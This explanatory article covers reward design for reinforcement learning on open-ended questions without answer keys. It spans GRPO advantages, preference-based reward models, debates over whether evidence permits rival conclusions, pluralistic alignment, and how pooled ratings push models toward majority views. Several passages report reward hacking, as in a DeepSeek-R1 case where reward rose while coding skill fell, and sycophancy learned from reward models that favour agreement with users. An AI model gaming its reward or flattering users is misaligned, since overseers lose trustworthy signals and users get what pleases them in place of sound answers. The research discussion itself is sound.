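# Reward signals for open-ended reasoning with no single correct answer

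## How models are trained by reward, and what an answer key provides

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it try things, scoring each attempt, and adjusting the system towards whatever scored well. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, use it after the model has learned to predict text from enormous collections of writing. The score for each answer is called the reward signal, and this later training adjusts the model to raise it. For a problem in arithmetic or programming, the score can come from an answer key or a set of tests, and this kind of training has made models much better at reasoning. But many questions that call for reasoning have no answer key, so the reward has to come from another source. For example, careful people make good cases for different conclusions about whether a state should ration health care by age, or which line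 of research deserves the next grant.

### From scores to a changed model

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and picks each one partly at random, using probabilities determined by its parameters. The same prompt therefore produces different answers, and training uses this variation by sampling a group of answers to one prompt and scoring them with a verifier. A verifier is any procedure that decides whether an answer earns reward, from an answer checker to a second language model. Training then updates the parameters to make answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

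Much current work does this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics. The earlier standard algorithm, PPO, needs a second network of about the model's own size to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO does without it and takes the group's average as the expectation. Each answer gets an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

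Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and four sampled answers end in 408, 398, 418 and 408. A checker gives them 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update raises the probability of every token in the two right answers and lowers it for every token in the two wrong ones, including the working. If one of the right answers reached 408 through two errors that cancelled out, those errors get the same credit as sound steps.

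The same arithmetic on other groups of four gives some less obvious results.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | all zero |
| 0.71, 0.70, 0.70, 0.71 | 0.705 | 0.005 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |

A model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong, because there is no contrast between them. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) proved that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the update equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplied by the contrast between the right and wrong answers, so an evenly split group gets the most weight. Using recorded success rates on about 215,000 mathematics problems, they calculated that with eight answers per problem, 44% of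 groups would be all right or all wrong and so contribute nothing.

The bottom row of the table matters most for questions without a key. Its scores, which differ by a hundredth of a point, are the kind that might come from an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. After the division, that small difference affects training exactly as much as the difference between right and wrong in the top row. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this effect by treating each score as true quality plus noise. When the answers in a group are about equally good, most of the spread is noise, and the division magnifies it to the same scale as a real difference in quality. In the paper's experiments on general chat prompts, dropping the division raised the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an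 LLM judge compares answers with those of a fixed model, from 48.7% to 52.6%. It made little difference on mathematics with a binary check.

Noise in a judge's scores tends to cancel over many prompts, but a consistent bias would add up. If a judge consistently gives essays on one side of a moral dispute 0.71 and equally good essays on the other side 0.70, training turns that small preference into a habit. Dropping the division reduces the push to the size of the bias, but the push still favors the same side.

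Something similar can happen when the reward is a share of votes. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommendation models, describes items that up to 40 people could name as suitable. In the worst case, the division gives an item that one person named the same advantage as an item that all 40 named. In practice, though, training with such averaged rewards sometimes worked well.

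### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a reward model on many such comparisons, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a person prefers one to the other. The reward model then scores new answers without human input. The method works for any task on which people have preferences, but the comparisons usually don't record why someone preferred an answer. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLBFF* that the top-voted reply is the funniest one on some Reddit forums but tends to be the correct one on a mathematics question site, a difference that the votes alone don't show.

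Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps this arrangement but replaces the people with an LLM judge. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) groups the two methods together as preference-based rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a typical case. To build a reward model for helpfulness, the developers had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of answers. It judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, because judges tend to favour an answer for its position. The developers averaged the four judgments and kept only pairs with a clear gap between the scores, which left 66,000 pairs. Repeating and shuffling reduces errors that vary from one judgment to the next, but doesn't remove a bias present in all four.

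With reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check replaces the preferences. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an openly released family of models. *Tulu 3* kept the RLHF objective, including a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, but replaced the reward model with a function that returns 10 if the answer is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise. Half of the about 30,000 prompts were mathematics problems, where the function extracted the final answer and compared it with the stored one. The other half were instructions with constraints that a program can test. Adding a reward model's score to the check made the results noisier, and the check alone did better on grade-school mathematics.

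According to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), developers mostly use rule-based and verifier-based rewards for mathematics and logic, and learned reward models for open-ended prompts. They often use both in one training run. For example, in its last stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1 received rule-based rewards on mathematics, code and logic, and reward-model scores on everything else.

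### What an answer key adds

The most obvious advantage of an answer key is that it saves human labor in grading. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an earlier model in the same project, learned from two equally weighted rule-based rewards, one for correct final answers and one for keeping to the required format. Training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, so it used more than five million answers that no person had to read. The share of problems the model solved at the first attempt on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. People still have to write the keys, and training usually relies on work that teachers and examiners did for other reasons. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) used 638,000 college-level exam questions for which experts had already written the answers.

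An answer key also gives the same result whatever the user wants to hear. The correct answer to 17 × 24 is 408, even for a user who hopes it is 400. An exact comparison with a stored answer is unaffected by warmth, confidence or length, so flattery can do very little to raise the score. Reward models lack this protection. Wang and colleagues list length and agreement with the user's beliefs among the features that earn high scores without making an answer better. Models trained on such scores can become sycophantic, telling people what they want to hear.

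A check against an answer key can reject a right answer in an unexpected form, such as 180 minutes where the key has 3 hours. Training can also go too far, even when the reward comes from a check. *Tulu 3* found that loosening the penalty for drift typically lowered the model's average benchmark score. Many questions also lack a simple key. Su and colleagues found that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in their data, and 45.4% of the questions drawn from many subjects, had a single-term numerical answer that rules could verify. For longer answers, they gave an LLM judge the expert's reference answer to compare against, which is easier than grading without a reference but still requires one.

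An answer key is perhaps most useful because it can reveal when another reward has gone wrong. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a case in which a model's reward kept rising as it trained against the helpfulness reward model, while its performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. The developers could see this because programs either pass or fail their tests. They limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps.

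If the model had only ever written essays, the rising curve would have looked like success, and the obvious check would have been to ask another judge. This happens in practice too. In its final training stage, DeepSeek-R1 gained about 25 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 17 on ArenaHard, two benchmarks on which a language model decides which of two answers is better, while its results in mathematics and code barely changed. The answers may have improved, but the helpfulness reward came from a language model that used ArenaHard's prompt format, so a higher score on that benchmark is weak evidence that people would find the answers better.

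An answer key also lets developers train a model without defining good reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers put no constraints on the content of its reasoning and judged only its final answers, because they thought human patterns of reasoning might limit the model. This works because bad reasoning seldom reaches the right number by luck, so over many problems the key indirectly filters the reasoning, and training without a key loses that filter.

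Making the check exact does not by itself restore the filter. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, turned pairs of answers from existing preference datasets into two-option questions asking which answer is better, so that a simple rule can mark the reply. The model's responses became very short, so they added a small amount of ordinary reward-model training. With that addition, the method beat reward-model training alone by an average of 3.29 points across seven benchmarks for the larger of their two reasoning models. The marking is as strict as in arithmetic, but the stored letter records which answer was preferred in the original dataset. That may match correctness when one answer is true and the other false, but on a question that divides people by their values, it would record which side the labellers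 took.

### Why a key may be missing

A question's subject does not reliably indicate whether it has an answer key. The exam questions that Su and colleagues used cover law, economics, management and psychology, and each has an agreed answer because examiners choose questions that have one. The same subjects also contain many questions with no agreed answer. A key may be missing for at least four reasons, which call for different remedies.

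Many outputs may be equally good. Two writers can produce two fine stories from the same prompt without disagreeing about anything. Zhang and colleagues count creative writing among the tasks with no unambiguous ground truth, and the danger there is that a model's responses become too similar. When Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with ordinary GRPO and a reward model, its quality scores rose, but the number of meaningfully different responses it gave to the same prompt, on a benchmark for novelty, fell from 5.28 to 2.08. That variety was worth keeping, but losing it did not bias the model toward one side of a dispute, because the stories were not rival claims.

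In other cases a correct answer exists, but we can't know it yet. Whether a research programme started today will have succeeded in fifteen years is a matter of fact, but no answer key contains it yet. Time or money can settle some of these questions, when the forecast date arrives or someone runs a trial. An unproved conjecture in mathematics is similar in a way, since a proof can be checked mechanically and rewarded once someone finds it. Other questions remain unanswered. There is presumably a fact about whether a crab feels pain, but no experiment so far has settled it to everyone's satisfaction, so researchers have to argue from anatomy, behaviour and disputed theories of consciousness.

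A question may also be underspecified. In one example from Li and colleagues, a user asks which shop to try first for a leather wallet, without giving a budget or any hint of taste. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered "Amazon" all four times. There may well be a best shop for this buyer, and the answer key is missing mostly because the prompt leaves out the information needed to identify it. The model could get that information by asking the buyer a question or two, or it could state what it had assumed.

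People also disagree on some questions because their values or starting assumptions differ. For example, two economists could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether a government should spend its next billion on slowing climate change or on relieving poverty now, because they give different weight to people not yet born. More data or more precise wording would not settle the disagreement. Yet each economist can reason well or badly from their own starting point, by getting the costs right or wrong, or by answering or avoiding the obvious objection. An answer key that listed "poverty" as correct would reward a careless case for poverty relief but not a careful case for climate spending.

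From here on, "open-ended question" means a question on which more than one conclusion can be defended well and there is no accepted method for choosing between them. Much of the technical literature uses the term more broadly, to include stories and jokes. The central case is disputes over values and starting assumptions, followed closely by questions like the one about the crab, where a truth may exist but we can make progress only by argument. Real questions often mix these two kinds with ordinary matters of fact. For example, a verifier can check a claim about how many tonnes of carbon a billion buys against evidence, even while the choice between the climate and the poor stays open.

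## What it means for several answers to be correct

When two careful people reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, one of them may have made a mistake that nobody has spotted. Philosophers disagree about whether both could ever have reasoned without a mistake. The dispute matters for training because a verifier that gives both people full marks seems to presuppose that they could.

### Can the same evidence support opposite conclusions?

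The uniqueness thesis holds that any body of evidence allows only one rational attitude toward any proposition. The attitude might be belief, disbelief, suspended judgment or an exact degree of confidence (a credence). Permissivism is the denial of uniqueness. As Jackson and LaFore point out in *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*, uniqueness is a claim about every body of evidence, so a single exception is enough to make permissivism true. A permissivist can therefore accept that most questions have a single rational answer. Many permissivists defend only an interpersonal version, in which two people with the same evidence may rationally differ but neither may switch between the two views at will.

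The simplest reason to be a permissivist is that reasonable disagreement seems common. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, uses an example from Gideon Rosen: palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it would be odd to conclude that most of them are irrational. A defender of uniqueness can reply with Alvin Goldman's point that people rarely share all their evidence. Jurors, for example, hear the same testimony but have different life experiences. Schoenfield accepts this reply for some cases but not for the palaeontologists, whose relevant evidence is mostly in books and papers that all of them can read. Counting a person's whole life as relevant evidence would implausibly mean that a philosopher who had shopped at more grocery stores in Ohio had evidence about dinosaurs that a palaeontologist lacked.

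Uniqueness also requires surprising precision. Suppose every raven anyone has seen is black. If uniqueness is true, there is an exact number of sightings, perhaps 28, at which it becomes rational to believe that all ravens are black. Schoenfield doubts that any general principle of reasoning could determine that number.

The best-known case for uniqueness is Roger White's, from 2005. His key premise, which *Extreme Permissivism Revisited* calls Objectivity, is that whether evidence supports a proposition does not vary from person to person. If so, evidence can't support both a claim and its negation, since whatever counts for one counts against the other. White also imagines someone who knows that the evidence permits both believing a claim and disbelieving it. She could study the evidence, or she could pick at random between a pill that makes her believe the claim and one that makes her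 disbelieve it. Either way she ends up with a rational attitude, so a permissivist seems to have no reason to prefer studying, which is absurd.

Schoenfield replies that people weigh evidence by different epistemic standards, roughly their ways of getting from evidence to belief, and that more than one set of standards is reasonable. White assumes a single standard, by which the same evidence would have to support opposing conclusions at once. On Schoenfield's view there are several reasonable sets of standards, and the evidence supports only one conclusion under each. This also explains what is wrong with the pills. Someone who trusts her standards to lead to the truth won't want a pill that gives her a belief that conflicts with them, or one that replaces them with standards she trusts less. She can't justify her standards without relying on them, but a defender of uniqueness is in the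 same position.

Thomas Kelly, replying to White in *Evidence Can Be Permissive* (2014), suggested one source of such differences. As William James observed, people want both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and they may reasonably weigh these goals differently. In Kelly's example, which Horowitz retells in *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"*, two people agree that the evidence favours the Democrat in a presidential election. The one who cares more about believing truths has a credence of 0.7 that the Democrat will win, while the more cautious one has a credence of 0.6.

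Kelly found this plausible without fully endorsing it, and Horowitz argues that it fails for credences. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared distance between a credence and the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. By that measure, someone whose credence is 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for keeping it and 0.25 for moving to 0.7. The penalties differ under the other measures that most formal work accepts, but keeping one's current credence still has the lowest expected penalty. Caring more about truth is therefore no reason to become more confident. Permissivists can still appeal to orthodox subjective Bayesianism, which, as Jackson and LaFore note, lets people start from different probabilities, so they can still differ after updating on the same evidence.

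A more awkward problem for permissivism is that if opposite beliefs can both be rational, some rational beliefs are false, and it becomes unclear why someone who wants the truth should care about being rational. Jackson and LaFore find this worry behind several recent arguments, including the one that Dogramaci and Horowitz (2016) give in *An Argument for Uniqueness About Evidential Support*. In reply, Schoenfield's *Permissivism and the Value of Rationality* (2019) turns the challenge against the uniqueness thesis. Verifiers have a similar problem. If opposite conclusions can both earn full marks, the score cannot lead a model to the true one. It can only discourage false premises and bad inferences, which is useful but less than an answer key provides.

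Developers don't have to settle the dispute before designing a reward, because under either view they can, for now, give equal scores to two careful essays that disagree about whether crabs feel pain. If uniqueness is true, at least one essay has reached the wrong verdict on the evidence, but there is no accepted way to tell which, so scoring one higher would be a guess. In that case we should expect better verifiers to score them differently eventually, whereas if permissivism is true, the scores might stay equal permanently.

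It is easier to see how several choices can be correct than how several beliefs can. Horowitz describes two people at a diner, one who prefers salty food and orders fries, and one who prefers sweet food and orders ice cream. Neither has made a mistake. The two economists with a billion to spend disagree about a more serious question, how much people not yet born should count, and it may have a true answer. But they could agree about all the evidence, so even a firm believer in uniqueness could accept that each chooses rationally given what they value.

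None of this requires relativism. On a standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, relativists about a subject hold that it depends on something else and varies with it, as justice might vary with local norms. Relativists often want to allow for what the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) calls faultless disagreement, in which everyone is correct. A permissivist about what killed the dinosaurs doesn't believe that everyone is correct. If an asteroid killed them, then a palaeontologist who blames volcanoes alone is wrong, however well she reasoned. Schoenfield's view does have a relative element, since what it is reasonable to believe depends partly on a person's standards. But only some standards are reasonable, and no one's standards affect what killed the dinosaurs.

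### Pluralism in models and disagreement among raters

Language model researchers have mostly asked what a model should output when people disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if it can be conclusively verified, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. It is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of the population would agree with it. The paper then defines three ways a model can be pluralistic, which lead to quite different behaviour on a question like whether a state should ration health care by age.

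An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers, either separately or combined in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Such a model would set out the case for rationing by age, the case against it, and any serious position in between. A steerably pluralistic model takes on a perspective when a user asks for it, so it could reason about rationing as a utilitarian would, or as a Catholic bishop would. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 30% of that population favoured rationing by age, about 30 of every 100 sampled answers should favour it.

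Distributional pluralism suits survey simulation but is a poor basis for rewarding reasoning, because it makes an answer's share depend on its popularity. Someone also has to choose the population. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that opinion distributions shift over time and often reflect structural inequalities, which a model would reproduce. Steerable pluralism is more helpful for scoring. Sorensen and colleagues observe that a difficult moral quandary may have only one faithful answer once someone specifies an ethical framework, so part of an open-ended question can become checkable. This works less well when the perspective belongs to a whole population, whose members disagree among themselves and whom a model may reduce to a stereotype.

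All three definitions concern which views a model expresses, and a model can express the right view for bad reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) measured both whether models reached the same decisions as different organisations and how closely they followed those organisations' decision processes. In one domain, models that differed greatly on process had about equally accurate outputs, so checking the outputs alone would not have shown which values the models were applying.

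There is a similar debate about the people who label text for training data. When labellers disagree about whether a comment is toxic, the traditional remedy is a majority vote. Dawid and Skene introduced a more refined statistical method in 1979. It assumes that each item has one hidden true label and estimates how often each labeller gets it wrong. If the same three labellers out of ten keep finding certain jokes offensive, the method will tend to treat them as unreliable. Perspectivists think this can throw away information, and they build models that predict what each labeller or group of labellers would say.

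*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works in this area and finds evidence that disagreement can reflect either real differences in perspective or noise. People from the communities concerned label gang-related language differently from academic annotators, and people's moral values influence what they find offensive more than their geographic or cultural background does. These differences are stable and have understandable causes. But one surveyed study found that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four tasks. A labeller who reverses her own judgment for no reason adds noise. So when judges split over two essays, it is worth asking the same judges again before concluding that the question is open.

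Treating disagreement as information doesn't guarantee that a model will capture it. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) evaluated several classes of perspectivist algorithm and found that they were better at predicting annotators who tended to agree with others. This is discouraging because a majority vote already represents those annotators fairly well.

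RLHF usually doesn't account for questions with several correct answers. Sorensen and colleagues argue that it fits a model to the average human preference, treating differences between people as noise. The dissertation *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* found that current instruction tuning makes models worse at adopting different subjective judgments, and that models tend to repeat one reply to questions that have many valid answers.

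### What a verifier would have to do

We can now describe a target for rewards on open-ended questions. A perspective is a set of starting assumptions, values or priorities from which someone reasons about a question. An answer has perspectival correctness if it is factually sound and well reasoned from an admissible perspective, whichever conclusion follows. (This is just a convenient label, and the field has no settled term for it.) A verifier that rewards perspectival correctness has to meet five requirements:

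1. It checks facts and logic to the same standard for every perspective. Otherwise a model can pass off a false claim as part of a viewpoint.
2. It gives equal scores to equally good reasoning for opposite conclusions. Otherwise training teaches the model to take a side.
3. It tells good reasoning from bad within a single perspective. A verifier that gave every essay 0.5 would be perfectly fair to both sides, and the model would learn nothing from it.
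4. It applies a stated rule about which perspectives are admissible. Otherwise a model can justify any conclusion by choosing assumptions that lead to it.
5. It does not give full marks to an answer that hides the existence of other defensible perspectives. Otherwise a model can learn to present a skilful case for one side as the only possible view.

Developers can use a conclusion-swap test to check whether a reward signal treats opposing conclusions equally. They take a strong argument for one conclusion, write an equally strong argument for the opposite one, and compare the scores. Someone has to judge whether the two arguments are equally strong, and that person may favor one side. Using many pairs, matched by people from both sides, helps because accidental mismatches tend to cancel out while a consistent preference in the scoring remains. Developers can also plant the same kind of error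 in both arguments and check whether both scores fall by the same amount.

The rule about admissible perspectives is probably the hardest part to get right. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) count a perspective as admissible if society finds it acceptable at the time, so the admissible set changes with norms. Surveys can estimate that set, which makes the rule practical. But in a society that took slavery for granted, this rule could have excluded a well-argued case for abolition. A rule that required only consistency and respect for established facts would admit the abolitionist, but also any slaveholder who reasoned consistently from repugnant values. Sorensen and colleagues allow extra restrictions imposed from above, for example for safety. Every version involves a value judgment, and stating the rule lets people see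 that judgment and dispute it.

Acknowledging other perspectives is a weaker demand than Overton pluralism. An essay can argue for one side throughout if it does not present the matter as settled. Acknowledgment matters because models often give confident or opinionated advice, and Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that such advice affects users' judgments. But it can be hard to check. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) tested language models on arguments about 100 controversial topics and found that the models overestimated the number of distinct viewpoints and misread concessions. An LLM judge with these weaknesses might count a rephrased argument as a second perspective, or mistake a concession beginning with "Admittedly" for a change of sides.

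### One dilemma and four answers

Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it, aged 30 and 70. Each has a 60% chance of surviving with the bed and no chance without it. If they survive, the younger patient can expect another 50 years of life and the older one another 15. Conclusion A is that the younger patient should get the bed. Conclusion B is that the doctors should toss a coin.

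The good answer for A calculates that giving the bed to the younger patient saves 30 years of life on average, against 19.5 for the coin, and then responds to the objection that counting years treats old people as worth less. The good answer for B does the same arithmetic and concedes that the coin saves 10.5 fewer years on average, but argues that both patients have an equal claim to be saved because each could lose all the life they have left. Both good answers acknowledge that thoughtful doctors disagree. The poor answer for A claims that the older patient would probably die even with the bed, which contradicts the facts of the case. The poor answer for B falsely claims that the coin saves just as many years.

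The table compares three ways of scoring these answers. The first uses an answer key that lists A. The second scores each answer by the share of people who agree with its conclusion, and here 70% prefer A. The third scores the reasoning, with numbers chosen to show what a good scorer might do. Each cell gives the score, then the advantage GRPO would compute from it.

| Answer | Key that lists A | 70/30 majority | Scorer of reasoning |
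|---|---|---|---|
| Good A | 1 → +1 | 0.7 → +1 | 0.9 → +1 |
| Good B | 0 → −1 | 0.3 → −1 | 0.9 → +1 |
| Poor A | 1 → +1 | 0.7 → +1 | 0.2 → −1 |
| Poor B | 0 → −1 | 0.3 → −1 | 0.2 → −1 |

The key fails in every respect. The poor answer for A loses no credit for its false claim about survival, and the good answer for B gets none for its correct arithmetic. Good and poor reasoning for A get the same score, while equally good reasoning for B gets the opposite one. In effect, the key accepts only perspectives that lead to A, with no reason given, and an answer for A that concealed the case for the coin would still earn full marks.

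Scoring answers by a 70/30 split in favour of A looks more moderate than using a key that marks only A correct, since B gets some credit. But after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, both methods give identical advantages, so the split trains the model exactly as if only A were correct. Dropping the division would only weaken the push towards A. A developer could instead reward the model for matching the split, so that about seven in ten of its answers favour A. The model would then keep producing some answers that favour B, but poor answers would still count as much as good ones.

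The scorer that grades reasoning treats the two conclusions equally, penalises both factual errors and separates good answers from poor ones. Because both perspectives here are respectable, the example doesn't show whether the scorer has a sensible rule for which perspectives to admit. It also might not penalise the good answer for A if that answer ended by declaring that no decent doctor could disagree. The scorer needs additional criteria to cover both problems.

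A real scorer would also have some bias. Suppose it scores the good answer for A at 0.90 and the good answer for B at 0.88. In a group with the two poor answers, their advantages are +1.03 and +0.97, so the bias hardly matters. But as the model improves, poor answers become rare. In a group with two good answers for each conclusion, the same scores produce advantages of +1 for A and −1 for B. Because a small bias can do little harm early in training but dominate the training signal later, there is reason to run conclusion-swap tests on the strongest essays available.

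### Does this permit anything, or create false balance?

Permissivists think only some questions allow more than one rational answer, which is a reply to the worry that a clever enough model could defend any conclusion and collect the reward. Horowitz notes that many of them accept only one rational credence when the evidence entails a claim, or when someone is about to toss a coin known to be fair. In the hospital example, choosing the younger patient saves more years of life than tossing a coin, whatever one's values. The admissibility rule excludes more answers, and whoever writes it has real power over what the model learns. So does whoever writes an answer key for a disputed question, though the choice is harder to see there.

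A subtler version of the worry accepts a more limited permissivism. *Extreme Permissivism Revisited* defends Moderate Uniqueness, the view that no evidence rationally permits both believing a hypothesis and believing its negation. Kelly's two election-watchers stay within that limit, because both think the Democrat will probably win. But if one essay confidently asserts that crabs feel pain and another confidently denies it, at least one of them takes an irrational position if Moderate Uniqueness is true. A verifier can account for this by also checking whether an essay's confidence fits its evidence. Two cautious essays could then both score well while leaning in different directions. The doctors, however, can't suspend judgment, because they have to choose which patient gets the bed.

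False balance is a more practical danger. A model rewarded for acknowledging several perspectives may start inventing a second side to questions that have only one. Sorensen and colleagues raise this problem and suggest that a model could state how much support each answer has, though they noted in 2024 that language models struggled to do so. Their definition also counts an answer as reasonable if significant swaths of the population agree with it. A verifier that applied only this definition would have to accept a false belief about vaccines if enough people held it. The verifier should therefore check factual claims before assessing which perspectives are reasonable.

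A verifier should also judge claim by claim whether there is one correct answer, since one topic usually contains both settled and open questions. The evidence has settled that burning fossil fuels warms the planet, but how much people alive today should give up to limit the warming is still open. An essay that recommends spending on poverty instead of climate can earn full marks, unless its argument depends on denying that the planet is warming. The economic damage from another degree of warming is only partly settled, because experts' estimates vary widely. A verifier can't require one figure there, but it can check that the essay uses a published estimate and mentions that others differ.

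## Reward models trained on preferences, and how they come to reward agreement

In the hospital example, scoring each answer by the share of people who agreed with its conclusion trained the model as if only the majority's conclusion were correct. Few developers would grade essays that way on purpose, but an ordinary reward model can come close to it, because a comparison between two answers records which one a person preferred but not whether they preferred it for its reasoning or its conclusion.

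### Turning votes into a score

With r for an answer's score, the Bradley-Terry formula is:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The sigmoid function converts any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the scores gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

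Suppose 100 raters compare two equally good essays, one for giving the bed to the younger patient (A) and one for tossing a coin (B), and 70 of them pick A because of their values. The best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap would be about the same if all 100 raters leaned slightly towards A but wavered, each picking it with a probability of 70%. It therefore doesn't distinguish a lasting moral disagreement from a near-tie with some noise. Asking everyone a second time would help to tell the two cases apart, but pooled data usually contain one anonymous choice per rater.

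The developer then trains a language model to raise this score. The usual objective is the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the exact solution to this objective to study what training amplifies. The solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward ÷ coefficient), then rescales the results to add up to one. If A and B start equally likely and the coefficient is 0.1, the reward gap of 0.85 becomes 8.5 in the exponent. The odds of A are then about 4,800 to 1, so the trained model argues for A more than 99.9% of the time.

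The table shows the same calculation for other splits and other coefficients.

| Raters preferring A | Fitted gap | Share of A, coefficient 1 | Share of A, coefficient 0.5 | Share of A, coefficient 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |

With a coefficient of 1, the trained model reproduces the raters' split exactly. With a coefficient of 0.1, even a 55 to 45 split becomes what most users would take for the model's settled opinion. Real training only approximates the exact solution and often stops early, so these figures show the direction in which training pushes a model, not how any particular model behaves. More encouragingly, the formula also implies that two answers with equal rewards keep their starting odds whatever the coefficient, so a reward model that gave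 equally good essays equal scores would not push the model towards either.

### Pooling as a voting rule

With more than two possible answers, the outcome of pooling is harder to predict. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse it in terms of hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, a passing mood or an odd reading of the instructions. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure used in voting. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

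Suppose the hospital data also include essays arguing for first come, first served. Sixty per cent of raters rank the younger patient first, the coin second and first come, first served last. The other 40% rank the coin first, then first come, first served, then the younger patient. The younger-patient answer beats each rival by 60 to 40, so its average is 60%. The coin gets 40% against the younger patient and 100% against first come, first served, so its average is 70%. The reward model therefore scores the coin highest, although a majority prefers the younger patient to either alternative. If the developer removes the first-come essays, the younger patient scores highest again. The answer with the highest score can therefore depend on which other answers are in the data.

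The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% pretended to like the coin least, its average would drop to 40% and their favourite would win.

Siththaranjan and co-authors give an example in which training on preferences harms a minority with a lot at stake. A company trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention the grants less. Suppose 80% of the customers have high incomes and, to use invented values, the information is worth 10 to each low-income student and −1 to everyone else. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so including it would do more good than harm. But training favours leaving it out, because 80% of customers prefer the answer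 without it and comparisons record only which answer each person preferred, not how strongly.

Pooling does not cause this damage when raters differ only by random noise of the same kind for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in that case, the reward model ranks answers by their average value. They also prove that no method can recover that ranking in every case from anonymous comparisons alone. It is not obvious that developers should always want this ranking, because it gives great weight to people with extreme preferences, including fanatics.

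### Detecting a divided electorate

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is to have the reward model output a range of scores for each answer. In the simpler version of distributional preference learning, the model gives every answer a mean, μ, and a spread, σ. The probability that A beats B is then

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A single 70/30 result still can't tell the developer much, because a small difference in means with little spread fits it as well as a large difference with a lot of spread. The information comes from comparing many answers. One that divides people will lose fairly often even to weak rivals, and the model can explain that record only by giving it a wide spread. In a test with artificial data, hidden differences between raters affected only the options above a certain value, and the model reported wide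 spreads for those options.

For a whole dataset, the method gives r², the proportion of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explain. Hidden context accounts for the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons and 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons. It fell to 0.53 when they combined the two sets without marking which was which, so the method detected the mix of standards without needing it labeled.

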